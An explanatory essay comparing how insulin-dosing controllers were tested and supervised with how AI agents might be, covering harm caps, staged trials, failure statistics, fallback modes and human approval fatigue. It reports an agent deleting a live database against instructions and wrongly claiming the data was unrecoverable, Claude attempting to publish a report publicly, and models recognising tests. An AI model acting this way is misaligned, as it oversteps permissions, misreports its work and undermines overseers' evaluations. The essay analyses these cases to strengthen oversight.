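A cap limits harm only if the thing it counts is closely tied to harm. If an agent may use up $N$ units of something, and the most harm that one unit can do is $k$, then

$$\text{total harm} \le k \times N$$

For insulin, a doctor can estimate $k$ from how far one unit lowers the patient's glucose. The value of $k$ varies between people and from day to day, but within limits, so capping the units also caps the harm. A spending cap works almost as well for direct losses, because each wasted dollar adds one dollar to the loss.

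Nobody can quantify $k$ for much of what agents do. A ten-word email can reveal a merger or end a contract. A limit on data volume would block a harmless gigabyte of public weather data but let through a password of a few bytes. Limiting an agent to ten emails a day prevents it from repeating a mistake a thousand times but doesn't limit the harm a single email can do. For actions like these, the useful options are to forbid them, require approval, or make them reversible.

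In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission, but it ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then reported that the data couldn't be restored. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it.

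Lemkin's instruction was part of the conversation, so nothing enforced it except the model. A cap on spending or on the number of commands wouldn't have helped, because the damage took little money and few commands. A cap of 50 changed records without approval would have made the command fail, if the database had counted the affected records before making the change final. But some commands remove a whole table without counting its records, so a separate rule would have to block those.

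The simplest limit that would have stopped it is a permission that lets an agent work only on a copy of the database, not the live one, while it is still building an application. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said within days that the company had begun separating the two databases automatically.

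## How were dosing systems tested before people trusted them, and would the same steps work for agents?

Replit's agent could reach a live database while its user was still building the application. By contrast, developers test an insulin controller on simulated people before giving it access to a real patient. They then test it on volunteers with medical staff close by, and later in hotels, summer camps and ordinary homes. Each step makes the setting more realistic and leaves less help nearby if the controller gets a dose wrong.

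### Three hundred virtual patients

In January 2008, the FDA agreed that a computer simulator built by researchers at the University of Virginia and the University of Padova in Italy could replace animal trials for testing dosing algorithms. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes the simulator's 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Each is a set of values for a model with 26 adjustable parameters, such as how strongly insulin acts on the liver. The adults need from 21 to 98 units of insulin a day. The simulator also imitates the errors of three commercial glucose sensors and the way two insulin pumps deliver insulin.

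To test a controller, a developer connects it to the simulator instead of a person. The simulator produces a sensor reading, the controller responds with a dose, and the simulator calculates how that dose changes glucose. A simulated overdose harms nobody, so developers can run tests they could never run on a volunteer. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* lists sensor dropouts, large calibration errors, communication failures and unannounced meals as examples.

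In April 2008, the FDA allowed a human trial with only simulated results as evidence. UVA Health's *Artificial pancreas could revolutionize treatment of Type 1 Diabetes* (2011) reports that five patients in Virginia and three in Padova then tried the system, and that skipping animal trials had cut development from several years to six months.

The simulator underestimated the most dangerous kind of error, low glucose. Such episodes were much more frequent in real closed-loop trials than among the virtual patients, according to *The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* (2014).

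Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, explain how they revised it. In the 2008 version, insulin moved glucose into the tissues at the rate

$$U = \frac{(V_0 + V_x X)\,G}{K + G}$$

Here $G$ is the glucose in the tissues, $X$ is the current strength of insulin's action, and the other letters are constants for each virtual patient. As glucose falls, $U$ falls too, so the drop slows down by itself. In real patients, insulin acts more strongly once glucose gets low. The 2013 version therefore adds a term:

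$$U = \frac{\big(V_0 + V_x X(1 + r\rho)\big)\,G}{K + G}$$

The constant $r$ sets the size of the effect. The new quantity $\rho$ is zero while glucose is at or above the patient's usual level, grows as glucose falls, and levels off at 60 mg/dL. The revision also added the body's own glucagon response.

The virtual patients also had flaws. In 2008, the developers had reliable data only from adults without diabetes, so they adjusted the averages to imitate diabetes and assumed that people with diabetes vary as much as people without it. They also set the virtual patients' usual glucose at about 140 mg/dL, while their later trials aimed for about 120, so the simulations probably missed some episodes of low glucose.

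The revised simulator produced about as many episodes of low blood sugar as researchers had observed in a trial of 24 patients after dinner and breakfast, with and without automated dosing. By then, 32 academic groups had used the 2008 version, so one modeling error had affected much of the field.

Dalla Man and colleagues also warn that both versions are valid only for a single meal. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains that a given meal produced the same simulated glucose curve at breakfast as at dinner, although people's insulin sensitivity changes during the day. Visentin and Schiavon later extended the model to a whole day in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*.

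Kovatchev and colleagues had stressed from the start that good simulated results don't guarantee good results in people. The 2008 simulator produced too few episodes of low blood sugar, and it took results from real patients to show this. Running the simulator more times would not have revealed the problem, because every run used the same equations.

### From the clinic to the home

Researchers had run closed loops on people at the bedside long before the simulator existed. *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (Templer, 2022) describes one that Arnold Kadish tested on a single volunteer and reported in 1963. The Biostator, on sale from 1977, drew blood continuously from one arm and infused insulin or sugar into the other. It was so bulky that it was used mostly in research.

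Testing in a clinic adds a real patient but keeps most other conditions fixed. Staff choose the meals, draw blood to check the sensor, and can give sugar within a minute. These studies showed early on that the systems had the most trouble controlling glucose around meals. Templer cites a 2008 trial in which patients' glucose rose less after meals when they gave themselves some insulin beforehand than when the controller did all the dosing. Most systems still use this hybrid arrangement.

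Developers can also test a sensor on people without letting it influence their treatment. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* describes such a study for the MiniMed 670G, the first commercial hybrid system. The 89 participants wore the sensors for a week but managed their diabetes as usual, and investigators told them not to act on the readings. On three of those days, staff drew blood every 5 to 15 minutes for 12 to 14 hours.

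When calibrated every 12 hours, abdominal sensors gave 154 readings below 40 mg/dL that staff could compare with a blood sample. None of those samples was below 40. About half were between 40 and 60, and nearly all the rest were between 60 and 80. The sensors were exaggerating the worst lows, and the investigators could measure this error before any controller acted on the readings.

Hotels and camps let people eat, walk around and sleep more or less normally with help nearby. El Khatib (2016) describes studies of children at a diabetes camp and a study of adults who slept in a hotel and had staff with them during the day. Other trials outside hospital lasted from 40 hours to 12 weeks, some in supervised settings and some in people's homes.

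Home trials showed how the systems performed with nobody there to fix problems. MDedge's *Closed-loop insulin delivery worked at home* reports that in one study the loop stopped unintentionally about once every five nights. Two people had severe hypoglycemia while using the system, one because of a user error and the other for unknown reasons. Both recovered. A simulator can include communication failures, but its developer has to guess how often they happen and how a sleepy person responds.

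### The trials behind two commercial systems

A pivotal trial tests the finished product on enough people to support an application for approval. For the 670G, 94 adults and 30 adolescents took part. They spent two weeks with the automation switched off, then three months using it at home, with a supervised hotel stay of just under a week along the way. (Counts vary a little: Shankara, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Study Design and Data Analysis of Artificial Pancreas Device Systems*, give 126 recruits, and the FDA evaluated 123.)

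*Pivotal trial of a hybrid closed-loop system in type 1 diabetes* (2016) reports no severe hypoglycemia and no ketoacidosis in 12,389 patient-days, or about 100 days per person. There were 24 episodes of severe high glucose. Innolitics' *MiniMed 670G System*, which reproduces the FDA's summary, reports that time in the target glucose range rose from 66.7 to 72.2 percent, a gain of about 1.3 hours a day. HbA1c fell from 7.4 to 6.9 percent.

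The trial had no control group, so the investigators compared each person's results on the device with their results from the two weeks before they started using it. People in a trial get training and attention, which can improve their glucose regardless of what the pump does. For that reason, *Closed-loop for type 1 diabetes* cautions that the trial supports only limited conclusions about how well the system works.

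The FDA's own guidance recommended a randomized design, but the agency departed from it for the device that opened the market. Shankara and colleagues attribute this to the manufacturer's two earlier systems, which could only suspend insulin. As a result, the device reached the market with good evidence that it was reasonably safe and weaker evidence that it helped. Insulin delivery is an imperfect model of staged testing because the FDA skipped part of a stage.

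Three years later, Brown, Kovatchev and Beck (2019) randomly assigned 112 people to another closed-loop system, Control-IQ, and 56 to an ordinary pump with a glucose monitor, for six months. Time in range rose from 61 to 71 percent in the Control-IQ group and stayed at 59 percent in the control group. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or 2.6 hours a day. Since the control group didn't improve, attention from researchers can't explain the gain. This also makes the 670G's result more believable, though its gain was about half as large.

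Neither group had severe hypoglycemia, and one person using the closed loop had ketoacidosis. The trial also exposed a software error that, in certain circumstances, wrongly stopped insulin for up to several hours or caused a wrong dose when delivery restarted. Nobody found the error until March 2019, when the trial was well under way, even though Control-IQ was a third-generation descendant of a university system. Nobody was seriously hurt, but the investigators suspended automated dosing for 33 people, who went back to running their pumps themselves for a median of 14 days until an update was ready.

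Brown and colleagues counted those weeks in the closed-loop group's results anyway. If they had left out the periods when the system was off, they would have measured only how well it worked while it was on.

New algorithms start again with small studies. Isaacs describes the first human trial of MiniMed Vivera, which Medtronic's diabetes business designed to cope without meal announcements. The 24 adults used it for three consecutive phases of three weeks each:

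| Phase | Time in range |
|---|---|
| Announcing every meal | 82.3% |
| Announcing no meals | 73.8% |
| Announcing meals when they chose to | 76.7% |

Time below 54 mg/dL stayed at 0.2 to 0.3 percent throughout, and no serious adverse events were related to the device. Without the announcements, participants spent about two fewer hours a day in range but still exceeded the usual target of 70 percent. However, they had started with an average time in range of about 83 percent on an existing system, so they were unusually good at managing their diabetes. The October 2026 roadmap for fully closed loops calls for representative participants for this reason.

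### What zero events can rule out

A trial with no disasters shows that disasters aren't common. How rare they must be depends on the size of the trial. If the true chance of a failure is $p$ per attempt, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce a clean record at least 5 percent of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

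because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works for time as well as for attempts. The 670G's 12,389 patient-days are 33.9 patient-years, so a clean record excludes, at 95 percent confidence, only rates above 3/33.9, or about 9 severe episodes per 100 patient-years.

A separate study tested the 670G in children aged 7 to 13. *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children* reports no severe hypoglycemia in 13,738 patient-days. The rule gives these limits:

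| Trial | Patient-years | Severe low-glucose episodes | Highest rate not excluded, per 100 patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 670G, adults and adolescents | 33.9 | 0 | 8.8 |
| 670G, children | 37.6 | 0 | 8.0 |
| Control-IQ, closed-loop group | 56 | 0 | 5.4 |
| All of them together | 127.5 | 0 | 2.4 |

The last row assumes that two different systems carry the same risk in adults and children, which is doubtful.

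In the year before the Control-IQ trial, 7 of its 168 participants had severe hypoglycemia at least once, a rate of about 4 per 100 patient-years. If the 670G's participants had the same risk and the device did nothing to change it, their trial would have had about a one-in-four chance of finding no episodes. The absence of episodes in that trial was encouraging, but it couldn't show that the 670G prevented severe hypoglycemia.

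Data from much larger groups of users become available only after approval. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* analyzed a year of data from more than 9,000 users, about 160 times as many patient-years as the closed-loop group had in the trial. Time in range rose by more than 10 percentage points, much as in the trial. But the analysis covers only people with twelve consecutive months of use, so it leaves out anyone who gave up. Giving up can be common. Templer cites a study of everyday 670G use in which 33 percent had stopped using the automatic mode within a year.

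### The same stages for an agent

Most of these stages have a fairly natural counterpart for an AI agent. Take an agent that handles refund requests for an online store:

| Insulin dosing | Refund agent | What the stage can newly show |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual patients | Invented customers and a copy of the store's records, isolated from the real ones | Gross errors and responses to rare faults |
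| A sensor that doesn't affect treatment | The agent records its decisions on real requests, while staff issue the refunds | Where it disagrees with experienced staff |
| Clinic, hotel or camp | Real refunds, each with a person's approval | How customers respond to it |
| Home use and pivotal trial | Small refunds without approval, for a random share of customers | Whether it does better than staff, and what goes wrong when nobody is watching |
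| Use after approval | All customers, with higher limits | Rare failures, and people who try to exploit it |

Running the agent in parallel with staff is cheap and safe, but it works best for single decisions. If the agent would have refunded \$40 and the employee refused, a supervisor can look at the case and judge who was right. But if the agent would have asked the customer for a photograph and the employee didn't, nobody knows what the photograph would have shown or how the case would have gone from there. Testing a controller on recorded glucose data has the same limitation, because the recorded glucose levels don't change in response to the controller's doses.

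The randomized stage is easier for the store than for a hospital because a computer can assign thousands of customers to the agent or to staff in a day. The store should copy Brown and colleagues' rule and count every request assigned to the agent, including those it hands back. Otherwise an agent could get an excellent record by handing back everything difficult. The store also has to keep enough staff to take over if the agent is switched off, as the Control-IQ patients did when the investigators switched off the automation.

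To be 95 percent confident that an agent makes a disastrous mistake in fewer than one task in a million, the store needs three million independent tasks without such a mistake. If one mistake turns up, it needs about 4.7 million in total. Tests this large are easier to run on agents than on patients, because a developer can run many copies of an agent at once. A thousand copies doing 100 tasks a day would finish three million tasks in a month.

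Independent trials are hard to get. Suppose the developer writes 3,000 different tasks and runs each one a thousand times. If the agent either always fails a given task or never does, the repeats add nothing, and a clean record excludes only failure rates above 1 in 1,000. Real agents fall somewhere between that case and full independence, as the repeated tries on *Humanity's First Exam* showed.

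### When the real work differs from the test

The rule of three also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the work. Suppose the tested kinds of task make up a share $c$ of what the agent will do after release, and nobody has tested the rest. After $n$ clean tests, the overall failure rate could still be as high as

$$p \le c\,\frac{3}{n} + (1 - c)$$

If the tests cover 99 percent of the work, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100 after three million clean results, nearly all of it from the untested 1 percent. This worst case assumes that the agent fails every untested task. It would probably do much better, but the tests provide no evidence of that. Testing alone can support a claimed failure rate of one in a million only if the untested share of the work is also below one in a million.

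Participants in insulin trials weren't a representative sample either. In the Control-IQ trial's closed-loop group, 62 percent of those who reported their income had household incomes of at least \$100,000, and only 6 of 112 people had an HbA1c of 9 percent or more. Everyday users still benefited. One likely reason is that patients differ mostly in things a controller already adjusts for, such as how much insulin they need. Where patients differed too much for a device to adjust, regulators limited it to the people it suited. The FDA first approved the 670G for people aged 14 and over, with a label warning against its use in children under 7 or in anyone who needs less than 8 units of insulin a day.

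A developer can restrict an agent in a similar way, by releasing it only to handle refunds and testing it again before it handles contracts. This works well for an agent with one job, but a general-purpose agent has no equivalent of age or daily insulin dose to show in advance which new tasks are too different from the ones it was tested on.

Unlike a patient's body, customers will also look for ways to exploit the system, such as wording that gets them a refund they aren't owed. A weakness that affects one request in a million at random can affect thousands a day once someone posts it online. Even if an agent passes every test on ordinary requests, the results don't limit how often it could fail this way. Developers need people to attack the agent deliberately, both before and after release, because outsiders will keep trying.

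The agent also has to stay the same, because the evidence from a trial applies to one combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions. The Control-IQ investigators fixed one known fault in their software and kept the rest of the system. Replacing an agent's language model, by contrast, can change its behavior on every task, including those it used to do well, which also makes approval harder. Even with the same model, an agent that stores notes from earlier jobs gradually becomes a different agent. The safest course is to return to parallel running after a large change and to rerun a fixed set of tests after a small one.

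### When an agent can tell that it is being tested

An insulin controller can't detect that it is in a trial, because its input is a glucose reading, which looks the same in a hotel full of doctors as it does at home. People behave differently when they know they are in a trial. The 670G study in children found that they kept automatic mode on for a median of 80.6 percent of the time, and attributed the slightly lower figure for adolescents mostly to less parental supervision. A control group deals with much of this, because both groups know they are in a trial.

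An AI agent can detect that it is being tested. A language model may notice that a customer's name is generic, that the company has no history, or that a password is suspiciously easy to find. If it then behaves more carefully than it would in real use, the test will overstate how well it behaves.

The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts published in February 2026, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. In January, Anthropic had given early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 to Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deceptive behavior. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo saw no flagrant misbehavior, but the model's output included so many remarks about being tested that Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's real tendencies without substantial further experiments.

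A model that mentions a test isn't necessarily behaving differently because of it. Testers can't assume that silence means it hasn't noticed, either, since some models have considerable control over what they write in their reasoning. The effect on the statistics can be severe. Suppose a model recognizes a share $r$ of its tests and never misbehaves in those, whatever it does in real work. Only the other tests count, and the limit becomes

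$$p \le \frac{3}{n(1-r)}$$

If the model recognizes 90% of the tests ($r = 0.9$), the failure rate could be as high as 1 in 100 even after 3,000 clean results, which is ten times the limit if it recognized none. If it recognizes every test, clean results set no limit on the failure rate, however many there are.

Models can also mistake the real world for a test, as in the break-ins that Anthropic reported in September 2026. A model that has learned to treat tests as harmless can do real damage if it makes this mistake. The network settings therefore have to isolate the model, and someone should check them before each run.

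Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognize by building them from records of real tasks, with the customers' private details removed. Parallel running is even harder to recognize because the requests are real, though a model may still notice that its refunds never go through. A limited release has no such signs of a test, because the customers and the money are real. Mistakes at this stage can do real harm, so it needs the caps on spending and on unchecked actions.

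A limited release also lets developers measure whether the agent behaves differently on real tasks than in tests. Suppose an agent breaks no rules in 3,000 tests, then breaks a rule in six of 3,000 similar real tasks. If it were equally likely to break a rule in either setting, the chance of all six falling among the real tasks would be 1 in 64. Developers should then stop trusting the tests and examine those six cases. A comparison of this size can detect a failure that happens once in 500 tasks, but it would almost certainly miss one that happens once in a million.

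## What did people keep doing, and what do agents' users do?

After the trials, no research staff are there to help, and the wearer does whatever the controller doesn't. In a hybrid closed loop, she still has to announce meals to the controller, respond to alarms, and take over dosing when the automation stops. Every two or three days she replaces the infusion set, the thin tube that carries insulin under her skin, and moves it to a new site. The MiniMed 670G also needed finger-prick readings to calibrate its sensor, and another reading whenever she wanted insulin for a meal.

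People who build their own systems have even more equipment to look after. *I spend more time on the ecosystem than on the disease* (Hansen and Langstrup, 2024) reports interviews with three Danes who do this. One, Jesper, spends much less time on his diabetes than he used to, but the devices need constant attention. The study also cites earlier research in which users had to be ready at any moment to repair, recharge or reconnect something.

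### Why meals stayed with the wearer

The FDA guidance lists meals among the disturbances a controller must handle, and for insulin they are usually the largest. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers the wearer's glucose by 50 mg/dL and covers 10 grams of carbohydrate. A plate of pasta with 60 grams of carbohydrate then needs 6 units, and without that insulin her glucose would rise by about 300 mg/dL. Her controller's largest correction in the overnight example was 1.1 units.

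The controller also detects the meal late. Say her glucose starts to rise ten minutes after the first bite, the sensor lags by five minutes, and the controller waits for two more readings to rule out noise. It then starts dosing 25 minutes into the meal.

| Minutes after the first bite | She announces the meal 15 minutes ahead | The controller detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Dose starts | −15 | 25 |
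| Insulin begins to act | About 0 | About 40 |
| Insulin acts most strongly | 45 to 105 | 85 to 145 |

Glucose often peaks about an hour after a meal begins, so the dose for an unannounced meal mostly comes too late to lower the peak. It also keeps acting after the body has absorbed the food. If the controller tries to catch up with a bigger dose, she may go low two or three hours later, so the controller has to respond cautiously and let her glucose stay high for longer.

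Trial results fit this explanation. *Closed-loop insulin delivery in suboptimally controlled type 1 diabetes* reports a 12-week randomized trial in which a hybrid system raised time in range by 10.8 percentage points. The benefit was smaller during the day, which the investigators attributed to meals and physical activity.

Her announcement doesn't have to be exact. If she enters 50 grams instead of 60, the dose is one unit short, and the controller can correct the remaining 50 mg/dL over the next few hours.

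### Handing control over and taking it back

A device that relies on a person has to pass control to and from that person safely. The FDA uses the term "entrance criteria" for the information a device needs before it starts an automated mode, and "exit criteria" for the information it gives the user when that mode ends.

Entrance criteria matter when a wearer has injected insulin by syringe. Medtronic's *MiniMed 670G Safety Information* warns that the pump doesn't count manual injections as active insulin, so users have to wait before turning automatic mode back on. Suppose the wearer injected 3 units two hours ago. By the straight-line, five-hour rule in the earlier example, 1.8 units are still active, but the pump records none. If the pump caps active insulin at 5 units, the true amount could reach 6.8. Because the pump can't detect the injection, this safeguard depends on the wearer remembering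 it.

For the fallback mode, the FDA uses the example of a sensor that becomes disconnected. The device notifies the user and continues to deliver the drug at a preset level. It should also tell the user:

- how much drug it gave while it was in automatic mode
- how the patient's vital signs have changed
- why it switched modes
- how to fix the problem

If the user later restarts the automation, the device should prompt her to enter any treatment she gave in the meantime, so that its dose limits still hold. The FDA also recommends that manufacturers allow for the time a user needs to react, and verify that users can do what the fallback mode requires.

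An insulin pump's preset level is normally the background rate that the wearer and her clinic have programmed. That rate may not suit a given night very well, but it is roughly what an ordinary pump would give her, and it is usually safe for hours. Stopping insulin altogether would be worse because it risks ketoacidosis.

Stopping can harm an agent's user too, but agents have no equivalent of a background rate, because there is no average action they could repeat until someone arrives. An agent moving 10,000 customer records to a new database might lose access to the old one after 6,000. If it stops, some orders will go to one database and some to the other. If it continues without being able to check its work, it may overwrite good records.

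The safe default therefore depends on the task. If the agent can undo its steps, it should restore the last consistent state, as a database does when a transaction fails partway. An agent paying 40 suppliers can't take money back, but it can finish the payment in progress and stop before the next one. In some tasks the agent can neither undo its steps nor stop cleanly, such as a negotiation in which the other side is waiting for an answer. The agent probably shouldn't start those tasks unless a person is available to take over, which amounts to an entrance criterion.

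Someone also has to choose the default before the agent starts, because agents can be bad at improvising one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at the company in which Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when that failed, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode, an automated check on each action the agent proposes, blocked this and asked the user what to do.

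Auto mode also has a fallback. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent needs a person's approval for each further action. This is sensible as long as the person reads the requests.

### Four ways that automation changes its user

Automation can make people worse at the jobs it leaves to them. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider four such hazards, which also apply fairly directly to people who supervise agents.

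| Hazard | What it means | With an insulin system | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Monitoring less often or less carefully, because errors seem unlikely | She stops looking at her glucose graph | A programmer stops reading the agent's changes |
| Automation bias | Believing the machine's information without checking it | She treats a false low reading although she feels fine | A manager accepts the agent's report that all tests passed |
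| Loss of situational awareness | Knowing less about the current state of the patient or device | She doesn't know how much insulin is active when the loop stops | Nobody on the team knows which files the agent has changed |
| Skill degradation | Losing the ability to decide and act unaided | She can no longer work out a meal dose | Staff forget how to handle a difficult refund |

Complacency and automation bias are easy to confuse. A complacent user doesn't check the system, while a user with automation bias checks it but believes whatever it shows. A louder alarm might help a complacent user, but a user with automation bias needs an independent source of information, such as a finger-prick test.

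A controller that works well can make its users less aware of the patient's condition. The FDA notes that if a device keeps a patient's measurement steady by changing the treatment, the alarm on that measurement may never sound. For example, a closed loop could hold a patient's blood pressure at a normal level with more and more medication while she bleeds internally. A nurse adjusting the drug by hand would notice the rising dose. The FDA therefore recommends that devices display how much they are giving, and warn users when delivery has stayed at its maximum for longer than expected.

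An agent that keeps a website running can hide a problem in the same way, by restarting a failing program every few minutes. The site stays up and no alarm goes off. Engineers should be able to see both whether the site is working and how many times the agent has restarted the program.

The guidance adds that manufacturers can't always predict these errors before people use the device in realistic conditions. It recommends that clinical studies record how users respond, including when a fault puts the device into its fallback mode.

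### Patients who switched the automation off

The 670G showed how much the work left to users could matter. Lal, Basina and colleagues (2019) followed 79 patients aged 9 to 61 in *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System*. About a third had stopped using automatic mode after a year, and at least 28 percent had already stopped by three months. Of the 26 people who had stopped by twelve months, 16 gave sensor problems as the reason. Three had trouble getting supplies, three feared low glucose, two preferred injections, and two stopped because of sports.

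Young people had similar difficulties. Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2019) reports that 92 children and young adults used automatic mode 65.5 percent of the time in the first month and 51.2 percent at six months. By then, 28 had stopped using it, and 21 of those had also stopped wearing the glucose monitor. The system still helped on average, with the group's time in range rising from 50.7 to 56.9 percent.

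*Real world hybrid closed‐loop discontinuation* (2020), which appears to cover the same 92 people, asked those who stopped for their reasons. They rated calibration, the number of alarms and the time the system took as its worst features. People with higher HbA1c at the start, who had the most to gain from automation, were also more likely to stop. Each additional percentage point multiplied the odds by 2.7.

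That pattern may not hold everywhere. In *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes*, six of 71 children stopped within six months and four more stopped later. Their starting HbA1c didn't differ significantly from the other children's. But even in this study, use of automatic mode fell from 78 percent of the time at four weeks to 63 percent at six months.

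The 670G often ended automatic mode by itself. *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children* reported an average of 5.8 exits per child each week during the trial, most often after a long period of high glucose. Each exit left a child or parent to deal with a problem the automation hadn't solved, sometimes in the middle of the night.

Later systems require less work from their users, and people seem to keep using them. *Closed-loop systems*, a review, credits Medtronic's second-generation 780G with fixing many of the 670G's faults. Another review, *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery*, cites data showing that large groups of people using the 780G, Control-IQ and two other systems typically ran them in closed loop more than 80 percent of the time. In *Real‐World Effectiveness and Safety of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System*, a recent study, only 4 of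 80 young people went back to injections within six months.

The newer figures, like the year of Control-IQ data, may leave out people who quit early. Some people also never start. In one diverse group of adults cited by *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*, 31 percent had never turned on the closed-loop feature. Still, the improvement is probably real, since the newer designs removed much of the work people had complained about.

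### Programmers who switched the supervision off

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user to approve each command and file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

In February 2026, Anthropic published measurements of how people used the agent. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, people with fewer than 50 sessions turned on automatic approval in about 20 percent of them, while people with 750 or more did so in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions.

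Users who interrupt more may be paying closer attention, and Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* links the interruptions to moments when something seems unusual. They may also interrupt more because they have stopped approving each action. A user who approves every action has little need to interrupt, since she can refuse the next request. Once she turns the requests off, she can intervene only by interrupting, and she has moved closer to being an observer on Feng and colleagues' scale of user roles.

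The figures also compare different people. Someone with 750 sessions has kept using the agent, presumably because it works well for her, and people who had bad experiences may have quit earlier. Interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell over time from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, according to The Greek Courier's repost of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

The agent's median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1 percent of turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 270 actions in 45 minutes, more than most people would want to approve individually.

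By August 2026, Anthropic had concluded that manual approval wasn't working. Users approved 97 percent of permission requests. About half of active command-line users had written rules that approved some commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off entirely.

An approval rate of 97 percent doesn't prove that anyone was careless. If only one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9 percent of them. To find out whether people were really checking, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. At some point in each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect. The researchers also ran the same commands past auto mode:

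| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89 percent. The share that testers blocked fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, which is what the FDA means by complacency.

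Adding the testers to auto mode would have stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, raising the total stopped from 937 to 943. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16. The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to recognize too.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and risked nothing, so they may have been less careful than a programmer with a live database. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption. But its data from real sessions show the same pattern. Among the sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the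 gap.

On August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

Users of the 670G and Claude Code both reacted to too many demands on their attention, but with opposite results. Patients tired of alarms turned off the automation and went back to dosing by hand, while programmers tired of approval requests turned off the supervision and let the agent run. Annoying users therefore tends to reduce an insulin system's authority but increase an agent's. A developer who adds more approval requests to make an agent safer may lead users to turn off approvals entirely.

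### Which decisions to leave to people

Claude Code's users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented before starting work, compared with 3 percent of its requests for individual permissions. Many of the plan rejections were probably about preferences and not safety, but the agent has to learn from the user what she wants the program to do.

Approving a plan is therefore a lot like announcing a meal, because both happen rarely, take a moment's thought, and draw on information that the machine lacks. Approving dozens of shell commands in an afternoon has none of these features. Reviewing every decision makes more sense as a temporary stage, while there are few enough cases for people to read them properly. Physicians did this at first with the language-model system that renews prescriptions in Utah.

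Boris Kovatchev, who helped develop the simulator that replaced animal trials, wants to give patients a more active part. UVA Center for Diabetes Technology's *CDT Researchers Find the Future of Diabetes Management Isn’t Automation* (2026) describes his idea of "co-regulation", in which the person and the system keep adapting to each other. Before changing her treatment, the patient can test the change on a digital twin, a computer model fitted to her own data. The system also adjusts its recommendations to her.

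In a six-month trial with 72 people who already used automated delivery, time in range rose from 72 to 77 percent, or about 1.2 hours a day, and HbA1c fell from 6.8 to 6.6 percent. These participants were already doing better than the usual targets when the trial began. Someone who gave up the 670G because it took too much time may not want to experiment with a simulator. Kovatchev regards full automation as a possible end point.

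An agent's user could do something similar by letting the agent work on a copy of the company's data and checking the result before the agent changes the original. This would also reduce her loss of skill a little, because she would keep practicing the judgment she needs when the agent stops.

Microsoft's proposals focus more on keeping control than on sharing the work. In September 2026 the company published a draft code of conduct for its own models. The 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*).

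An insulin pump already behaves like this. When it reaches its cap, it leaves the wearer's glucose high rather than delivering more insulin another way. The rule would also have covered the report that Claude tried to publish on a public site. But a model that fails halfway through moving 10,000 records can obey the rule and still leave a mess, so the rule needs a fallback mode. The rule also relies on training the model to comply, and nothing outside the model enforces it.

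Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, assumes that such training can fail. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports on an article in which he argues that companies should treat every advanced model as a powerful insider who might make mistakes or come under an attacker's control. He says the limits on what the model can reach and do should be kept outside the model, and that it should leave a tamper-proof record that people can read. He also says an authorized person should always be able to pause the model or shut it down mid-task.

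The ability to stop it seems worth having for any agent, and insulin pumps have it too. But someone has to notice a problem before using it, and the evidence from Claude Code suggests that people watching a mostly reliable agent will often miss the problem. Stopping also doesn't undo what has already happened. A wearer who suspends her pump still has active insulin in her body, and a manager who stops a purchasing agent still has the orders it placed without review. The cap on those orders limits how much she has to sort out.

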